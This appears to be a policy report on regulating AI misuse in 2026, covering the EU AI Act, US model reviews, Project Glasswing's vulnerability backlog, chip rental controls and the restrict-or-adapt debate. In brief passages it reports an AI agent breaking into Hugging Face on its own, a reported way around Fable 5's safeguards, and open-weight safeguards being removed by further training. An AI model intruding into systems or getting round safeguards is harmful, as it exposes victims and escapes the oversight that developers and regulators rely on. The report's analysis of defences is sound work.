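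Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a tougher bill in September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to \$250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

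### The voluntary federal review

The federal government has moved faster where it didn't need Congress. By May 2026, all five leading American developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, although no statute guarantees its existence.

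On 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order creating a review of models that could pose serious cybersecurity risks. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and that agencies may not turn the review into a licence requirement. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

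CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the details of its review of AI models in August but had not published them by 10 September. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there is little to hide yet, and that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. But if the details stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the review is any good.

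Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review exempts open-weight models. There is a case for the exemption if open models trail closed ones, because the government will already have seen most of their abilities, though not without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the hacking test. A developer can fix a closed model after release, so a review beforehand matters more for an open one. The leading open-weight developers are also Chinese and would be unlikely to volunteer for review.

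### China's rules on AI services

China's binding rules for generative AI took effect two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. China's internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, and the Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Later rules on labelling AI-generated content took about a year from draft to application. An existing agency issued the Interim Measures without having to wait for a new law, as with the American biologists' guidelines of 1976.

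China's interim rules define generative AI by the text, images and other content it produces, which fits chatbots better than agents that take actions. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little about someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model. According to The Next Web, Stanford's Graham Webster finds that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. The interim rules are good evidence that a government can regulate AI within months, but they were mostly designed for risks other than those posed by cheap, widely available agents.

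### Which rules cover agents

The AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. European Commission officials say in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to include agents, but they call their thinking preliminary.

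An agent's duties under the Act depend on its use. An agent that books restaurants mainly has to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An agent sold for sorting job applications will also face the high-risk duties from December 2027. The duties are harder to determine when a manager asks the restaurant agent to sort job applications. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the Act for relying on a system's "intended purpose", because an agent can work out how to reach goals that its developer never considered. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 mention agents and would treat linked actions as high-risk if they serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

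The Act's treatment of criminal misuse is also indirect. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the text contains little about it, but developers of the most advanced models who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to assess and reduce risks such as hacking and large-scale scams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

Criminal law already covers people who use agents for fraud or hacking, as in the Seoul case. The US executive order of June tells prosecutors to prioritise AI-enabled cybercrime but gives them no new criminal powers, as Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026) points out.

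Computer-misuse laws generally require that somebody meant to gain access, which is difficult to show when an agent breaks in on its own, as one did at Hugging Face in July. A victim could sue for compensation instead, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that as of mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law on liability for agents' actions. Courts were applying negligence, contract and product liability law by analogy, with inconsistent results.

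### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in the month they took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests went to leading developers and covered safety, security and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Such requests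 can lead to formal proceedings but are not accusations of a breach. The trade site Forkast (2026) counted no fines in the first 32 days.

The European Commission's AI Office is small for its job. It had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forkast put the total at roughly 165 by autumn. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Low pay makes hiring difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the office's senior technical staff earn \$52,000 to \$109,000, compared with \$126,000 to \$175,000 at Britain's AISI and far more at AI companies.

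National authorities enforce most of the other rules, and many countries are further behind. UA.News reports that fifteen months after the deadline for naming regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not named theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

### Why training-compute thresholds weaken

Some rules apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of computing operations. The AI Act imposes extra duties for systemic risk on general-purpose models above $10^{25}$ operations, and the FRONTIER Act would start at $10^{26}$. The operation count is convenient because developers know it before anyone has tested the model, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

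The first problem is that, as training methods improve, a given ability needs less computation each year and eventually falls below the threshold.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations today and efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the cost of running models. About 18 months from now, a developer could train a model with that ability while staying below the EU threshold. Over the 52 months between the Act's proposal and the start of its duties for general-purpose models, the same rate would have cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of more than 100.

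Using more computation when the model runs is another way around a threshold. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with a tenth of the computation could match larger ones on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, by using 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase needed at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match those token counts, but both figures fall within the 10 to 100 times that earlier research found. A regulator who looks only at training would not see this extra computation, and the user may be the one adding it rather than the developer.

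Extra tokens eventually stop helping, and models with more training do better at any given budget. Larger models also tend to have a bigger advantage on hard problems. On a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still useful, but is more worried that developers could use cheap tokens to produce training data for better models of the same size. Public data can't show whether developers are doing this.

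Thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to find the developers most likely to reach a new ability first, but a much worse way to find everyone who has an older one. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting regulators use other criteria as well. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

### Which measures fit into the preparation window

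| Measure | Counted from | Months | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review of closed models | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 | No |
| China's interim rules | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8.5 | Yes |
| EU nudification ban | Lawmakers' letter, January 2026 | 10.5 | Yes |
| California's law on frontier developers | Bill, January 2025 | 12 | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 32 | Yes |
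| Power to enforce those EU duties | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 44 | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | 80 to 88 | Yes |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the starting events differ. Even so, the preparation window for a new ability is about four to ten months, and only the first two measures, neither of which came from a legislature, fit within it.

Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, for example, appeared in April 2026, so a window of four to ten months closes between August 2026 and February 2027. A law that took as long as the nudification ban would have applied in late February 2027, slightly too late even for the ten-month window. A law that took as long as the EU's duties for general-purpose models, counted from their proposal, would have applied in August 2030.

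The EU had enforcement powers by August 2026 because it had started work five years before anyone knew about Mythos Preview. Its rules cover open-weight models that pose systemic risk. A regulator that already has broad powers and staff can question a developer within weeks, while a government that must first draft a law will almost always be late. The EU's AI Office can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded, so it has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

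Developers' commitments can take effect the day a company makes them, as Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview did, but they bind only the companies that volunteer. Z.ai, for example, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Governments can also act quickly as customers. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. That decision punished a company for keeping safeguards, so procurement will protect the public only if the buyer wants safer models.

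### The case for delay

The EU had practical reasons to postpone its high-risk duties. Companies are supposed to follow technical standards that explain what words like "accuracy" mean for a given system, but in 2026 the standards bodies had not finished them. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. If the duties had applied on time, companies would have had to comply with terms that had not been clearly defined, much as steamboat owners in 1838 had to employ "skilful" engineers under a law that didn't define the word.

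Classifying systems without guidance is also hard. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Some companies might have spent a lot of money complying with rules that didn't apply to them, while others might have wrongly assumed they were exempt.

More time can improve the rules. The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, had no specific duties for the models behind today's agents. Lawmakers could add them only because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared.

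The Greens/EFA group has called the Omnibus deregulation under the pretext of cutting red tape. The postponement deprives job applicants and others affected by high-risk systems of protection for at least 16 months. It makes much less difference to organised misuse, because fraudsters would not have registered high-risk systems anyway. The duties on general-purpose models are more relevant to such misuse, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement doesn't affect the AI Office's powers to enforce them.

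Some delays were avoidable even without the missing standards. Austria, Belgium and Croatia could have appointed regulators, and the AI Office could have hired more technical staff. Inspectors need time to learn the job, so a government that waits for the final text to hire them adds another delay after the law applies.

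## Whether limits on access buy enough time

A law usually takes a year or more to put in place, but a developer can restrict a model on the day it is ready. The limits that developers and governments tried in 2026 delayed access to dangerous abilities by a few weeks to most of a year. That gave well-staffed software companies enough time to fix many flaws in their own products, but it was probably too short for the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's shared code.

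### Giving defenders the model first

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to trusted users before releasing it to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (techAU, 2026, *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles*).

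By late May, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

Progress was much slower on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

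The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings of all severities, of which Anthropic had published 7,349. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports left about 5,300 published findings, and 217 of those were marked as fixed. Fifteen of the fixes had appeared since 8 September. At that pace, fixing the rest would take about 50 years.

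The ledger almost certainly misses some fixes, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and it leaves out what the partners fixed in their own code. But there is still a shortage of people to review the flaws. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers also spend time on false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity.

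VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. That may be right, but exploitation would also be low if defenders were fixing flaws before attackers found them.

The defenders' head start depended on what other developers did:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since announcement |
|---|---|---|
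| 7 April | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5 is available to the public | 3 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 8 |
| By 12 June | Fable 5, a public model of the same class, is on sale | 9 |
| Late July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 16 |

On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Willison pointed out on 30 April that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already generally available. So the partners had exclusive access to this level of ability for only about three weeks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

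But GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were closed models with safeguards, and the delay before anyone could use the same ability without safeguards has been much longer. Kimi K3 fell well short in the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and by December, eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open-weight model had matched all of its hacking abilities in published tests. Most of that delay came from keeping the weights private, which a developer can do while selling the public access to the model. Restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners added a few weeks.

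Staged release is mostly voluntary, so a private company chooses which hospitals, banks and countries get protection first. The US government did, however, ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI companies can now alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

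### Checking who the users are

Identity checks let a developer open a model to more people without opening it to everyone. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes access in tiers based on how risky a tool is and whether the user can show a legitimate need for it.

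These checks delay an impostor for as long as it takes to forge credentials or steal an account. Nobody seems to have measured that delay, but the hacktivist who attacked European parties ran a month-long campaign on stolen access. Checks on biological tools may also be weak when the method behind a tool is public, because a coding agent might be able to rebuild it. AISI has been testing whether agents can.

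Checks are also hard to introduce quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, because that was the only way to be sure of complying at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government appeared to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but that Anthropic had seen the method find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details.

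The government lifted the order after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Until then, defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

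### Banning accounts

An account ban works only on the developer's own service, and only after the developer notices the misuse. It delays an offender until they open another account or switch to a downloaded model, which may take an afternoon.

Bans matter more to a company that needs millions of answers from a closed model to distil it. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who said better protection against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. According to another source, Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google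 and Meta because those from Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder to use. Bans can therefore make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, but by much less if some leading developers don't enforce them.

### Licences for renting chips

The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting the same kinds of chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

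On 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, extended the licence requirement to this remote use. Chip sellers and data centre operators, wherever they are, need a licence if a data centre gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that sellers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Some operators who already provide such access have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

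Moonshot trains its models largely on rented overseas chips. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects this six-month gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, and that its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. This is one unnamed person's account of a worst case, and BIS may grant some licences.

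Doubling the gap between releases would not double the open-weight lag. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and skipped every second release, half of all new abilities would arrive on schedule and half would arrive six months late, for an average extra delay of three months. The delay would be longer if the chip shortage also made each model weaker, and shorter if DeepSeek or Z.ai released a comparable model in between. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a similar estimate, with the lag growing from between three and six months to about nine, though it attributes the growth partly to the crackdown on distillation.

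A company can get around the rule by staying under the threshold, hiding who owns it, or buying smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions restricted Nvidia chips found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Developers can also get more out of the models they have. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that it matched models about three times as large. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give itself that authority.

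Slow enforcement weakened earlier controls. After the 2022 restrictions, Nvidia designed a slightly slower chip for China, the H800, and the US government took about a year to ban it. Swanson and Tobin reported in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* (January 2025) that Chinese companies stockpiled the chip before the ban, and that DeepSeek said it had trained a leading model on them.

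Chip controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can release the model and let foreign hosts run it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggested in 2025 that this partly explained why Chinese developers were so committed to open release. If so, the controls delay new models but make it more likely that anyone can download them.

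In the longer run, much depends on Huawei, whose chips several Chinese developers are adapting to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but said the switch could later leave China less exposed to such controls. None of this affects someone who already has a model's weights, since running the model takes far fewer than 750 chips.

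### Limits on what developers publish

The most direct way to delay misuse of open-weight models is for their developers to withhold the weights. No country with a leading open-weight developer appears to require this for dangerous models. The United States created a licence requirement for exporting model weights in January 2025, but it covered only closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Developers weren't planning to publish those anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said it wouldn't enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

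A developer can also remove a dangerous ability from a model before publishing it. Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without this and other precautions. The model still did better than its predecessor. Removing the data therefore slowed the spread of hacking ability but didn't stop it, probably because general programming skill is also useful for hacking.

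Filtering may work better in biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and found that filtering effectively minimised their knowledge related to biological threats. Most other safeguards on open-weight models fail after a few dozen steps of further training. Filtering is harder to undo because a user has to train the model on the missing material rather than just train it to stop refusing, but someone with the right data can still do that. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well on open-weight protein models but might not survive further training.

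China has also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The measures were still drafts in the autumn, and it is unclear whether they would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both.

### How long the delay has to be

A delay is long enough if defenders can find the weakness, build a defence and install it before attackers get the ability without safeguards. If the preparation window lasts $W$ months, the condition is

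$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{install}} < W.$$

Software can meet this condition. Each of Mythos Preview's partners found hundreds of serious flaws in about a month, and an open-source patch takes about two weeks. Security researchers usually wait 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install the patch. Together, these steps take about three months, less than the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July for hacking.

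The sum assumes that somebody starts work on the patch immediately. If one volunteer has twelve serious flaws to fix and each takes two weeks, the last patch will be ready after about five and a half months rather than two weeks. The total is then eight months, which fits within a ten-month window but not a four-month one. A second volunteer would save nearly three months, about as much as the average delay in the Moonshot example. Paying maintainers is probably an easier way to gain that time than policing the world's data centres.

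Some users never install the patch. If 30% of the remaining unprotected machines get it each month, 24% are still unprotected after four months and 3% after ten. If only 15% get it each month, as might happen in a group of small hospitals, 52% are still unprotected after four months and 20% after ten. A longer window helps these slower users most.

Publishing a patch can also shorten the time defenders have, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In the October tests, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits this way. Once a patch is out, an attacker may need only days to exploit the flaw, so installing updates automatically matters more than having a few extra months before open-weight models catch up.

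Biological defences can take much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Vaccinating half the world's population took about another year. The total was nearly two years, even though development was exceptionally fast and built on years of earlier research. If attackers could design a new pathogen ten months after defenders gained the same ability, defenders working at that pace would need to have started more than a year before they gained it.

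This comparison is too pessimistic in some ways. An attacker still has to make, test and release the pathogen, which takes time even with a downloaded model. Some biological defences are quick to deploy, such as an update to the software that screens DNA orders. And governments can stockpile masks or monitor sewage for unusual viruses without knowing which pathogen to expect, so they can start before any model is dangerous.

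### Restrict for longer, or prepare for the spread?

One strategy, often called nonproliferation, is to keep dangerous AI abilities away from the public for as long as possible. Its supporters argue that some people would use AI to attack a power grid or release a disease if they could, and that a single successful attack might kill millions. They want to track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and strengthen safeguards against misuse.

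The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts most of this account of the danger but rejects indefinite restriction, mainly because the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restricting a given level of AI ability would likewise mean monitoring a few large data centres at first, and later people's home computers.

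Nuclear controls have at least had a physical bottleneck to rely on, enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that they still required decades of diplomacy, constant investment and even military confrontation.

Restriction also has costs long before it becomes that invasive:

- **Research.** Some safety research needs the weights themselves, as AISI notes, and outside researchers can't test a model they aren't allowed to use.
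- **Competition.** Many of Glasswing's first partners were already among the largest technology companies. They could secure their products with a tool that smaller rivals didn't have.
- **Poorer countries.** The January 2025 framework let 18 American allies import unlimited chips but capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100s each by default, going by the figures in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from just over 15 countries.

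Patches to shared software protect people in countries without a partner if those people install them, but the patches don't help a hospital that relies on its own old software.

Toner has found that supporters of restriction, when pressed, often want only to delay open releases by a year or two, and she supports that kind of delay. She also thinks chip controls can more realistically limit access to the very latest models, whose training can take hundreds of thousands of chips, than keep an older ability from someone with eight chips in a basement.

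The other strategy treats the spread of an ability as likely and uses the delay, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who develops and uses AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. With ransomware, for instance, police could deter some attackers by arresting others, a hospital could patch its systems, and tested backups would let it reopen quickly after a successful attack.

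Society may not adapt in time, and Glasswing's backlog supports this objection. Finding flaws became much easier, but the number of people able to fix them hardly changed. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, that several threats could arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous, leaving no buffer at all.

She replies that better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer, by letting defenders start earlier. Writing in 2025, she thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so governments could start on defences without waiting for a model that did it well. That suits biology, where the slowest defences need a head start of a year or more. It works less well for hacking, because the jump in capability in April 2026 exceeded previous trends and defenders need access to the new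 model to learn which flaws it can find.

The two sides could agree on most of what to do in the next year, including staged releases and keeping the most dangerous weights private. They differ on what to do if no adequate defence is ready when the delay runs out. Supporters of restriction would tighten controls on models and chips. Another option for biology is to control physical materials by screening everyone who orders DNA. Unlike a model, synthetic DNA has to be made and delivered each time, so a supplier can still refuse an order after a model's weights are public.
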